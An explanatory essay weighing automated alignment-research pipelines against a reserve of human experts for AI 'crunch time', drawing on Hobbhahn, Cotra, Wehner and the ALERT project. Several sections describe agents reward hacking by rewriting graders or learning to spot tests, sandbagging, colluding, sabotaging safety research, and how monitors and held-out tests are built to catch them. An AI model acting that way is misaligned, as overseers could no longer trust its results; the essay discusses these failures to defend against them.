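# Preparing automated alignment research or recruiting human reserves before crunch time

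## The choice and what each option consists of

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is related to work on control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the leading developers still have no clear method for training models that pursue the intended goals, even as they hand more of their own research to AI. By August 2026, AI agents led 26% of the research and development work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

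Many people who work on alignment expect a period, possibly short, when AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still steer the outcome. They call it crunch time and expect most of the decisive safety work to happen then. A funder or research group that agrees must decide how to use its limited money and staff beforehand. It could build an automated research pipeline, meaning the tasks, evaluations, datasets, software and computing access that turn AI labour into usable research. Or it could recruit a human reserve, a pool of vetted people who keep other jobs and have agreed to switch to safety work when called.

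### Crunch time and what preparation assumes

In 2021, Eli Tyre asked how people should prepare for the last few years before very powerful AI arrives. Tyre started from the claim, then common among alignment researchers, that most alignment work would happen in those years, so earlier work was valuable mainly for making the later work go better. Tyre called this period, which could last from a few months to a few years, "final crunch time" to distinguish it from a looser use of "crunch time" for the whole century.

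Most of Tyre's suggestions concerned the human researchers. They should secure access to the most capable systems, study the relevant fields in advance, and find out how much rest they need to do their best work. They should also get used to adopting new AI tools quickly, since new ones might appear every month. One reply proposed something close to a reserve, a network ready to draw on people who have no good reason to work on alignment now but would make it their main concern once crunch time began. Another question in the same discussion was who would declare that crunch time had begun. Without an agreed procedure, people might spend much of the available time arguing about it.

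Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave a fuller account in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In her version, the period starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at one or more leading companies. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten to thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. At that point, she wants society to move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from the next generation of systems. Alignment research comes first on her list, followed by work such as finding and patching software flaws and preparing for new pathogens. She noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their public safety plans.

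Preparation is useful only if people notice the period as it approaches and it lasts long enough for them to act. Cotra puts the minimum at six months to a year, even if nobody deliberately slows AI progress. If an AI system passed some threshold and became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, people probably would not notice in time. Her plan would fail, and neither a pipeline nor a reserve would help much. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research gives a wider range in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), where he finds it plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely determine how AI turns out.

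AI must also become useful for safety before it becomes uncontrollable. Cotra describes an unlucky ordering in which AI systems excel at AI research and nothing else, not even safety research that looks very similar. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such a narrow system is not very troubling in itself. Cotra replied that it might still find a training method that quickly produces a general superintelligence, and the months before that would have yielded nothing for safety. She thinks the danger is smaller for technical alignment work than for moral philosophy or policy design, because much alignment work resembles the machine learning research that AI already does well. If AI does not become useful for safety in time, the pipeline will have no AI capable of doing the research, whereas human experts can still do some work unaided.

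The usefulness of AI labour also depends on whether people can trust it. An AI system with goals of its own could deliberately do poor safety research. Human reviewers would then have to either check everything, which would slow the research, or check little, which would give the system room to do harm. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control techniques can get honest work from early systems. She is more worried that companies won't choose to use them for safety. She thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies kept their AI labour on capabilities, so that of 100,000 AI workers, each as able as a very smart person, perhaps 100 worked on safety. Money spent in advance by outsiders would not directly change that decision, though a company would find it easier to move AI labour to safety if the tasks and software were ready.

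### The vocabulary of automated research

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan, carry out work in many steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents. A language model alone produces only text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a way to work with other agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together, which means a capable model can look weak if its scaffold is poor.

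An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and revises the methods with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AARs built on Claude Opus 4.8 each took on a single known failing of language models, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and looked for additional training that would reduce it.

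To set an agent to work in this way, someone has to supply tasks, which are problems with defined inputs and criteria for success. A task suite is a collection of tasks, and a grader is the procedure that scores an attempt. In programming, the grader can run the code and check whether it passes its tests. Research is often harder to grade. Anthropic points out, for example, that experts may disagree about whether a survey of evidence is complete. A problem is outcome-gradable if people can measure success by an agreed score. At the other extreme, a hard-to-supervise task has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it goes wrong in systematic ways.

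When an agent can try hundreds of ideas against the same test, some will raise the score on that test without helping anywhere else. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, which whoever is developing the method, human or AI, does not see during development. In the experiment on alignment failures, the team tried the best method for each failure on a held-out benchmark, then in open-ended conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and then on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. If an improvement disappears under these checks, it was probably specific to the original test.

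Reward hacking, the worse problem, means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines it where the score comes from an automated checker that the agent can read and alter. The hacks there are often programs with several steps. Suppose a team asks an agent to make a model more honest and scores the model with a questionnaire. The agent might train the model to recognise the questionnaire, or it might rewrite the marking script. Either would produce an excellent score without making the model more honest.

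### What goes into a pipeline

A funder who chooses the pipeline pays for these tasks and scores, and for the data, software and computing needed to use them. Hobbhahn distinguishes two levels of ambition. At the modest level, AI runs a procedure people have designed, such as generating thousands of test questions about a model's behaviour. At the more ambitious level, AI takes over the research itself, including the ideas. In 2025 he thought many procedures were ready to be handed to AI and was much more sceptical about AI taking over the research, but he argued that people could already prepare for both.

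Automated researchers might produce thousands of proposals, and the people in charge would have little time to understand any of them before choosing. Preparation therefore includes developing measures of progress that are good enough to sort the proposals and hard for an agent to game. It also includes describing a stock of research projects precisely enough to hand over to the automated researchers. Hobbhahn suggests that in some fields researchers should spend a meaningful part of their time writing such proposals instead of carrying them out. The software should work with a new model on the day of its release, much as a programming assistant improves when its maker replaces the underlying model. Computing access can mean credits for a company's models, rented processors or chips that the funder owns.

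Hobbhahn gives the example of monitors, which are AI systems that watch other AI systems for bad behaviour. To improve a monitor, a team builds many simulated workplaces in which an agent does a complicated job and sometimes does something forbidden. Ideally the forbidden act is easy to verify afterwards, for example by looking for a specific string in a file. The team can then score any monitor by whether it caught the act, and automated researchers can vary the monitor's instructions or training and try again. He thinks that with the right setup, a team could spend a million dollars or more on computing and see steady gains.

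Writing the tasks takes skill. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the subject should independently agree on whether an attempt passes, and that every task should come with a working solution to prove it can be solved. Even professional test sets contain flawed tasks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical computing tasks, found that an agent could fail because the task didn't say where to save a script, but the grader checked only one location. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the most likely cause is a flaw in the task.

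The same guide describes 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures as a good start, but that advice is for product teams, which can find their failures in customer complaints. Starting a pipeline for alignment is harder because somebody has to know what a failure would look like before it has done any damage.

### What goes into a reserve

*Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022) gives a detailed specification for a reserve called ALERT. Kulveit and technicalities had run a research group during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they designed ALERT for emergencies of all kinds rather than AI in particular. It would have 30 to 50 reservists, each with a probability above 90% of being able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would support them, legally registered and with money in its account, and managers would be on call. The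 reservists would meet every year for exercises of 7 to 14 days. Somebody would monitor the world for a clearly specified level of risk, agreed in advance, and crossing it would lead to activation, meaning that the reserve would be called up.

The money therefore goes on finding people, vetting them, reaching agreements with their employers, training them and maintaining the trigger. Other proposals give more detail on some of these items. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) recommends contracts arranged in advance and a National AI Reserve Corps for the United States, a pool of technical experts from different sectors who would get their clearances before a crisis. This corps would serve the government in national security emergencies, so its members would need a different mix of skills from a team of alignment researchers. Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist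 Emergency Response Team*, an attempt to revive the earlier design, would ask committed reservists to seek their bosses' permission to leave their regular work in an emergency. For the trigger, the *Sentinel funding memo* pairs a reserve with a team of forecasters who follow current events and alert the reserve when they judge the risk of a large catastrophe high enough.

These are mostly plans. According to the Manifund proposal, ALERT lacks execution, not theory, and several people took up parts of it after 2022 but each gave up.

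Unlike a permanent researcher, who draws a full salary and produces research from the start, a reservist costs much less between emergencies and produces little until activated. Kulveit and technicalities considered a full-time team on standby for an emergency, but feared that the people they most wanted would sacrifice too much by waiting. Ordinary recruitment after an emergency starts risks bringing in too few people too late. The Institute for Law & AI found that the US government's existing routes for bringing in outside experts fall short of the speed and scale that an AI crisis would demand.

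Training programmes serve a different purpose. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) announced the second round of MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established mentors to help them enter the field. Its graduates do not commit to joining when needed, and those who find alignment jobs cannot serve as reserves because they already do the work. Such programmes also tend not to reach the people a reserve would want. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field's main fellowships suit people early in their careers but fail those in mid-career.

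### Why the two options compete

The two options compete for money. Cotra said that more than 80% of her organisation's grant money went to salaries, and she expected that within a few years most of it might go to AI labour instead. A donor can move money within weeks, but experienced alignment researchers are much harder to find. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or similarly permanent disaster. That includes all kinds of work and all levels of seniority, so the number who can judge alignment research well must be considerably smaller.

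Each plan needs those few people early. In a pipeline, they decide which failures matter, write the tasks and look for loopholes that an agent would exploit. In a reserve, they judge whether, for example, a cryptographer with no background in alignment could become useful within days, and then train that person. Senior researchers who spend the spring interviewing candidates have less time to write evaluations. Organisers are scarce too. *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* cites two surveys in which AI safety organisations found senior management and operations posts hardest to fill. The pandemic group behind ALERT often ran short of project managers who also had research skills.

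The overlap is only partial. Software engineers with little knowledge of alignment can build much of a scaffold, and lawyers can register a dormant organisation without researchers' help. Some expert work could serve both options. A well-made research task, with a known solution and a score that experts accept, would test a human recruit about as readily as an AI agent.

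## The case for building automated research pipelines first

The main reason to build a pipeline first is that people will have little time to prepare one once AI systems are good enough to do safety research. They will need to know what to ask the systems for, how to score the answers and how to stop the systems from cheating, and they can settle much of that now. Hobbhahn makes the fullest version of this argument in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, and Apollo Research has acted on it. One of Apollo's job advertisements, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, lists work on "automating the entire evals pipeline" (evals are evaluations of a model's behaviour or abilities).

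### Why Hobbhahn wants to start now

Hobbhahn thinks people will almost certainly have to automate some safety work eventually, and perhaps most of it. Safety already gets less attention than capabilities, companies will automate capabilities research anyway, and people would struggle to make superhuman systems safe without AI help. The remaining question is whether to wait for better models.

Hobbhahn thinks it is a bad plan to wait until AI can replace a top researcher and then ask it to solve alignment. The developer would need some reason to trust the system before giving it so much influence. The request is also very vague, and a more specific one would be more likely to get the developer what it wants. Finally, the system might return a plan so complicated that people couldn't tell whether it was good unless they had already thought hard about how to judge such plans.

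His distinction between automating a process people have designed and automating research itself matters for timing. A designed process can be automated in stages. People write down a simple procedure for AI to carry out, then make it more sophisticated and add expert knowledge, until agents do most of the work and people steer and check. For research itself, he expects AI to handle progressively longer and more open-ended projects, from well-defined 30-minute projects where its own ideas are mostly useless to open-ended projects lasting months where its ideas match a top researcher's.

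Agents have moved some way up that scale since 2025, when he doubted that AI could take over research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing methods, though on well-specified problems.

Hobbhahn wants researchers to use the first model that can help with each task, because AI will master different tasks at different times. He expects AI to take over much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help much with threat modelling (working out what could go wrong). A team that waits for one model to do everything loses the progress it could have made in the meantime, which makes the next model less safe. Researchers also need ways to measure whether a model recognises a test before they rely on its test results, because a model that does may behave well only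 for the test.

He wants researchers to be able to plug in each new model immediately and get a gain in safety. His example is a trusted monitor, a model that people trust enough to watch other models. Before the release, the team prepares tests of whether the new model would collude with other AI systems, a way to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), and evaluations for serious misalignment. It also prepares the safety work the model will do, such as attacking other models to find their weaknesses. On release, the team first checks for sandbagging. It then establishes either that the new model can serve as a trusted monitor or that a smaller, already trusted model can watch it. If the misalignment evaluations also come out well, the new model starts work.

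Hobbhahn expects that AI systems as good as top researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants it done, because a head start of even a few months would let one generation of AI help make the next one safer.

Organisations also need time to change. *Building AI Research Fleets* (2025) describes an "institutional overhang", in which AI improves faster than organisations learn to work around its weaknesses. It advises research groups to keep thorough documentation that AI can use, put one person in charge of automation and start from the way they already work. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who argued for a new organisation to do this, guessed that setting everything up could take more than two years. If this one guess is even roughly right, a funder who waits for clear signs of crunch time will probably start too late.

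### Building one pipeline, step by step

Writing evaluations is a good task to automate first. Hobbhahn considers it a narrower skill than AI research in general and easier to reduce to rules. He thinks specialised systems could maintain millions of good evaluations at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of such a system, a free tool that generates tests for a behaviour the researcher specifies.

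The researcher first chooses the behaviour and describes it precisely, with example transcripts if possible. One of Bloom's published examples is self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. In a typical test, the model is given several abstracts for a research paper, all about equally good, and told that it wrote one of them.

AI then writes the scored tasks. In Bloom, an agent reads the description and works out how the behaviour might appear. It then writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. An agent plays the user and simulates the responses of any software tools. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Using Bloom, the team took only a few days to devise and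 generate evaluations of four behaviours, which it ran on 16 models.

Some automatically written tasks will be bad. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, started with 450 automatically generated candidate environments. Human psychologists checked whether each was realistic, consistent and faithful to the original task. After this audit and the removal of duplicates, 394 remained. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also had people review its scenarios, and in each of three rounds used their reasons for rejection to rewrite the generator's instructions by hand. Correcting the generator takes longer than deleting a bad task, but it should prevent the same mistake in thousands of later tasks.

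The scorer needs its own validation. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) presents an agent that handles evaluation from planning to the final report, but still treats judging the quality of its evaluations as a key challenge. In one of two checks, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as the people did. This figure may overstate the judge's agreement with people, since the team had refined its instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

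For the other check, they instructed models to show ten different quirks and tested whether Bloom could tell them from the same models without the instruction. It succeeded for nine, failing only on self-promotion, which the ordinary models showed about as often. Planted quirks are useful because the researchers know the right answer. A model that hides its behaviour would presumably be harder to catch, and the team found that newer Claude models often recognised that they were being tested.

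If automated researchers train models to improve a score, the team must also hide a held-out test from them. Chen and colleagues gave their agents the names of three to five benchmarks for each failure but never mentioned another, which they kept where the agents could not reach it. The agents never saw any test questions; they submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator returned the scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues similarly removed the correct answers from the agents' environment and had the agents submit predictions to a remote server.

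The formula for the score can also discourage cheating. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gains nothing by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, though this check was loose enough that a drop of ten points could pass.

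The next requirement is a fixed computing budget. Every method in this experiment got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip, so an agent could not win just by training for longer. The evaluation needs a fixed budget too. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much reasoning the evaluating model did, the ranking of the tested models for self-preferential bias changed considerably, although the least biased model stayed the same.

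The pipeline must log what the agents do. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper on its method before training, then froze the text so the agent could not revise its reasoning to fit the result. The agents then posted their results and code to a shared forum with a leaderboard. Wen and colleagues kept such records outside the agents' working environment so the agents could not delete them by accident. One of Hobbhahn's commenters suggested numbering each version of the scoring rule so that nobody compares scores produced under different rules.

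Finally, the pipeline should send doubtful cases to a person. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with middling average scores gave unstable results when repeated, which makes them obvious candidates for review. A judge can also be confidently wrong. The same commenter proposed sending a random 1–2% of cases to human annotators, which could catch errors the judge never flags.

### Why proposals and metrics come first

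When agents can easily run experiments, people spend more of their time choosing the experiments and judging the results. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is already moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Hobbhahn's advice to prepare research proposals and metrics in advance follows from this shift. A detailed proposal also means the AI has to supply less insight.

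Proposals help most when many projects can run at once. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, Hobbhahn expects agents to begin with small variations, such as trying several versions of one component in an existing method. An agent could work through a long list of these without a new idea. A new approach is much harder to delegate, and he thinks the best preparation is to decide how to recognise a good one. He says the field has struggled with that question for five years.

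Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a researcher's written starting idea did not improve their results. Those agents already had good benchmarks, so benchmarks may matter more than written ideas when a problem is well defined. Writing the idea down may still help with less defined problems, because it forces someone to define success.

Hobbhahn also wants methods that reliably produce more safety as people spend more on computing, and asks which could turn $1 billion of computing into predictable gains. To find one, he proposes a small research organisation with a $2.5 million grant. It would spend $1 million (40%) on staff, $1.1 million on computing for experiments and $400,000 on a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before. If the results improved predictably, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise, the funder would close the organisation or try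 again with a similar budget.

### Wehner's forecast

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026), Jan Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. A tenfold speed-up means that a field makes as much progress in one year as it now makes in ten. If capabilities research reached that speed two years earlier, for example, companies could build much stronger systems while alignment problems remained unsolved.

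Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers meaning that automation should help more. He combined his own judgement with ratings from three AI models, giving his own more weight. The table shows his ratings averaged across the five safety areas and across the five capabilities areas.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
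|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Need for labour rather than computing | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Capabilities research has clearer measures of success than safety research and depends more on engineering, and companies have more reason to automate it. Safety research's one large advantage is that it needs less computing, so extra AI labour should go further. The scores for the two groups overlap, with control (5.78) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities (5.93) both scoring higher than improvements to the algorithms for training large models (5.37), which need a lot of computing. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04,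 mainly because researchers find it hard to tell whether they are making progress.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He is unsure of the ratings and the weights, and the result is sensitive to the weights. He leaves out how easily researchers can divide the work among many agents and where human decisions would slow it down. A general advance in AI might also speed up every area at almost the same time, which would make the order matter less. One reader objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little creativity, when past leaps have come from new ideas. Wehner agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if AI progress came from a different kind of system.

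Even so, preparation might help with feedback, which researchers can improve in advance. Without the factor for clear feedback, the gap between his two averages shrinks from 1.24 points to about 0.08. Wehner recommends building models with known misalignment for others to study, and simulated environments in which one team tries to slip harmful actions past another. Chen and colleagues also worry about feedback. They expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so each test will take longer and alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

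The forecast also gives some support to recruiting human experts, who will stay valuable for longer if safety research remains hard to automate.

### Moving money from salaries to AI labour

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said she expects funders' spending to shift from salaries to AI labour. She wants funders to be ready to spend a great deal on AI labour quickly, if outsiders can still get the best models.

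For now, she proposes that a funder track how well AI does the work of each organisation it supports, and encourage those organisations to test repeatedly whether they can automate it. The funder should also record spending on AI labour separately, so that staff can see whether that share of spending is rising in step with what AI can do. It could also favour kinds of research that AI does well. In October 2025 she thought it plausible that AI would become very good at mathematics, in which case the funder might support more mathematical approaches to safety.

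The difficulty is partly bureaucratic. At Cotra's organisation, a fairly junior employee usually proposed a grant, which passed through two to four layers of approval. She did not think anyone would trust that process with a billion-dollar decision to automate one line of research. Wiblin added that a funder's leaders might hesitate for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion without results. AI might also become excellent at technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking. The funder's staff would then have no daily experience of how useful it had become, and might miss the moment to act. Making smaller grants for AI labour in the meantime would give them some of that experience.

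Cotra's former employer, Coefficient Giving, now seems to be increasing both kinds of spending. In 2026, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described encouraging grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for talent. It also announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will expand alignment research. The researcher David Demitri Africa wants organisations to favour hiring people who can build tools around AI labour or who are especially good at directing Claude. A funder that wants to buy AI labour later therefore still needs to pay salaries now.

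### The same tools may speed up capabilities research

Wehner concedes a significant risk that tools for automating safety research will also speed up capabilities research. *AutoGym* (2026), for example, automates the construction of gyms, simulated environments for testing agents, that are hard enough to challenge leading models, and its method isn't limited to safety. Hobbhahn points out that a pipeline for writing evaluations could, with slight changes, produce training environments. He has safety training in mind, but a company could presumably use the same technique to train a model to program better.

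How much this matters depends on what the funder builds. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build general-purpose scaffolds, and Hobbhahn guesses that most of them already have automated pipelines for capabilities. Another general scaffold from a charity would probably add little to either their progress or safety. Tests for deception or documentation for specialised safety software should help safety researchers much more than anyone else. Wehner's ratings for available data support this, since AI has far less public material to learn from in safety than in capabilities.

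So the objection is a reason to spend on the parts specific to safety, though these are not always easy to separate from the rest. For example, a realistic simulated office for testing monitors could also train agents to do office work. One response is to keep such work secret, as a commenter on Hobbhahn's post did with a startup proposal. But then other safety groups can't use or improve the work, and may have to build it again. Wehner suggests that companies could instead give safety researchers a new model for a month before using it to improve capabilities, though an outside funder can only ask for this.

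Wehner still thinks the tools would speed up safety much more than capabilities. That is a judgement, and his forecast does not test it.

### Automation may leave theory behind

Some alignment researchers have a deeper worry about which work the pipeline would automate. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post warned that success with experimental work alone could be dangerous, because AI might begin to improve itself rapidly before people had a theoretical and philosophical framework that would hold for superintelligence. Good scores might make this more likely if companies took steady progress on the measurable problems as evidence that the other problems were under control.

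Hobbhahn accepts part of the premise. He thinks automating designed processes will make little difference for now to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, because progress there depends mostly on new concepts. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* also argues that how far AI can automate research depends mostly on how conceptual or empirical the research is. Using more agents may not remove this limit. Cotra notes that a deep theoretical problem may require several insights, each building on the last. A hundred AI systems working in parallel might find each insight sooner but would still have to find them in order.

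Defenders of the pipeline reply that it frees people to do theory. Wen and colleagues argue that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem takes time away from vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement more. Freeing that time helps only if the field has people who can use it well, and a funder that has moved most of its money from salaries to computing may be supporting fewer of them.

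Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post wanted theoretical questions with reliably checkable answers, such as theorems. This would bring part of the theory into the pipeline. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem describes the safety problem that needs solving.

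## The case for recruiting a human reserve first

The main reason to recruit a reserve first is that capable people can switch to a problem nobody planned for. To build a pipeline, people must decide in advance which safety problems the AI systems will work on, and they may choose the wrong ones. Even a good task suite will be of little help if it has no task for the problem that turns out to matter most. Supporters add that colleagues take time to learn to trust each other, so nobody can create a good team in the week it is needed.

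### Why prepare people instead of tasks

Kulveit and Gavin Leech (forum name "technicalities") designed ALERT because they believed some short periods matter much more than others. Years of preparation may be the best way to influence some of these periods. For others, they think the best realistic chance comes while events are happening, when powerful people are making the decisions, more money is available, and it is easier to tell which actions would help. Leech later tried to get the organisation started.

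Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who later revived ALERT and renamed it Sentinel, applied the argument to AI. In his Manifund proposal he called a reserve "a bet on variance", meaning that the more surprising the future turns out to be, the better a reserve compares with the alternatives. Unlike people who write a task suite, a reserve's organisers don't have to predict what form dangerous AI will take, or even whether the next catastrophe will involve AI. A task suite that tests for sycophancy, for example, won't help much if the urgent problem is that copies of a model are passing each other hidden messages.

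The argument is weaker for crunch time than for emergencies in general. Alignment researchers have discussed crunch time since at least 2021 and already know much of the work it will require. They know less about which alignment problem will be hardest, or whether AI will be any good at solving it. A reserve would be most valuable in Cotra's unlucky ordering, where AI doesn't become useful for safety research in time.

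A reserve would bring in people who otherwise wouldn't be working on alignment at all. Existing organisations can also redirect their staff. Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities, commenting on the ALERT proposal, said that his organisation moved five researchers to full-time work on COVID-19 in March 2020. It found no opportunities there that were better than its normal work, so it soon kept only one of them on the subject, for another six months. Alignment organisations would gain little from redirecting staff at crunch time, since their researchers already work on alignment.

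The evidence on trust comes mainly from the pandemic. Epidemic Forecasting, the group that Kulveit and Leech worked in, advised legislators and international bodies and published research in leading journals. Kulveit and Leech think it was effective only because its core members already knew each other from a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or from the Czech effective altruism movement. They also think the group would have done much better if its members had trained together and settled their differences over management, communication and commitment beforehand.

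This is one group's account of its own work, but others have reached a similar view. A commenter on Tyre's *How do we prepare for final crunch time* speculated that many groups of two to four people could greatly increase their output once they trusted each other, knew they shared the same goals and had learned how to talk to each other. If so, the commenter thought, they should lay this groundwork before crunch time. Former US officials told the Institute for Law & AI that civilian reserves are particularly prone to coordination failures because their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. Without regular joint training, reservists may not know who is in charge or what others expect of them.

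### From recruitment to activation

Kulveit and technicalities wanted to fill ALERT's 30 to 50 places with people who could learn quickly, including enough specialists to cover fields such as machine learning, medicine and international relations. They also wanted lawyers, hardware engineers and people who could deal with journalists. They suggested recruiting academics, consultants and self-employed people, who have more control over their time than most employees. PhD students can often change projects at short notice if their supervisors agree, sometimes without extra funding.

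A reserve for alignment could be narrower, and its organisers would probably look for mathematicians, security specialists and machine learning engineers who work on something else. They might approach people directly, as the organisers of an event called Praxis did. According to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, Praxis's organisers used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade, then invited them to two days of talks and discussions on AI safety. One reader doubted that organisers could know before such a workshop who was committed. This doubt matters more for a reserve than for ordinary recruitment, because an employee who loses interest usually resigns, whereas a reservist might not mention it until called up.

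Kulveit and Leech admitted that their requirements for reservists were severe but thought enough people could meet them. If each reservist was more than 90% likely to switch at two days' notice, a roster of 40 would supply at least 36 people on average, but the emergency that prompted the call-up might also persuade many employers to keep their staff. Sempere asked reservists to get their bosses' permission in advance and wanted funding so that they wouldn't bear the whole cost of leaving their work. He also wanted some reservists available in every time zone.

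Reservists would probably form teams of five to ten, each focused on one field. The dormant organisation behind them might consist of several charities, registered in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. It would have more managers than it expected to need, because a lack of project managers with research skills often held up Epidemic Forecasting.

An alignment reserve would also need research managers. Suppose 30 mathematicians arrive because a company suspects that its newest model is sandbagging. Somebody has to break that suspicion down into questions that each newcomer can start on, work out which questions depend on others, and notice when a line of work is unproductive. An administrator with no research background would struggle to do this, and so might a researcher who has never managed anyone. A funder should therefore find a few good research managers before adding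 more people to the reserve.

The yearly exercises would deal with an invented crisis or a minor real one. Sempere preferred exercises that surprised participants, or that had them solve a useful but non-urgent problem as if it were urgent. In an alignment reserve, the exercise could be real safety research, which would produce something useful and show which recruits were good at it. At 7 to 14 days each, 30 to 50 reservists would spend between 210 and 700 person-days a year on exercises, roughly the working time of one to three full-time employees.

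Between exercises, a small permanent staff would keep in touch with the reservists, coach them in useful skills and maintain a record of their contacts in government, research and philanthropy. The designers considered these contacts vital because policymakers would otherwise have little reason to listen. One commenter questioned whether the organisation should be dormant at all, since it could use the quiet years to earn the trust of the institutions it would later have to work with.

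Finally, somebody must decide when to activate the reserve. Kulveit and Leech describe the threshold as relatively low in one passage but want a high bar for activation in another. A low threshold gives people more time to act but leads to false alarms, which employers won't tolerate for long, while a high one may bring people in too late. Kulveit and Leech also expected most of ALERT's value to come from unforeseen events, and it is hard to write a threshold for those in advance.

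Crunch time may be easier to define, but it has no obvious first day. The reserve could be called up once AI agents lead a certain share of the research at a top AI company. Outsiders can use this measure only if companies keep publishing the figure. Whatever the measure, the funder, the reservists and their employers would need to agree on it beforehand.

### What happened to ALERT and Sentinel

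ALERT made a promising start. By October 2022 it had seed funding, a board that included specialists in AI and biological risks, and 50 candidate reservists. Leech reported that he had made good progress towards hiring a director and other key staff, after 30 interviews and trials. Two other organisations had offered to share their threat-monitoring systems.

The candidates never became a working reserve. One person who thought he had signed up wrote that he had heard nothing and wasn't sure he was on the list. Leech apologised and said he was leaving confirmations to the eventual director. In June 2024, replying to a question under the Kulveit and technicalities proposal, he said that ALERT had consisted of five people and a list of contacts to the end. The main obstacle was that he had been trying to find a leader and raise money at the same time, when each depended on the other. He thought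 this might have been because he didn't have enough influence himself.

Joel Becker, who gave money to the later version, thought Open Philanthropy hesitated to support projects like ALERT because it wanted an exceptional person in charge, though he warned that he might be misremembering. If he was right, the problem was finding a director good enough to satisfy a large funder. Reservists were much easier to find, as the 50 candidates had come forward within about six months.

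Sempere tried a cheaper approach, asking a few people for $20,000 to $50,000 each and putting in some of his own money. He thought seeking a large budget was a distraction because big funders are slow to act and to trust people. But he could not simply take over the old list. According to Sentinel's history of the project, ALERT asked its potential reservists to sign up again on a new form, and the great majority did not. A list of interested people can evidently lose most of its value if nobody maintains it.

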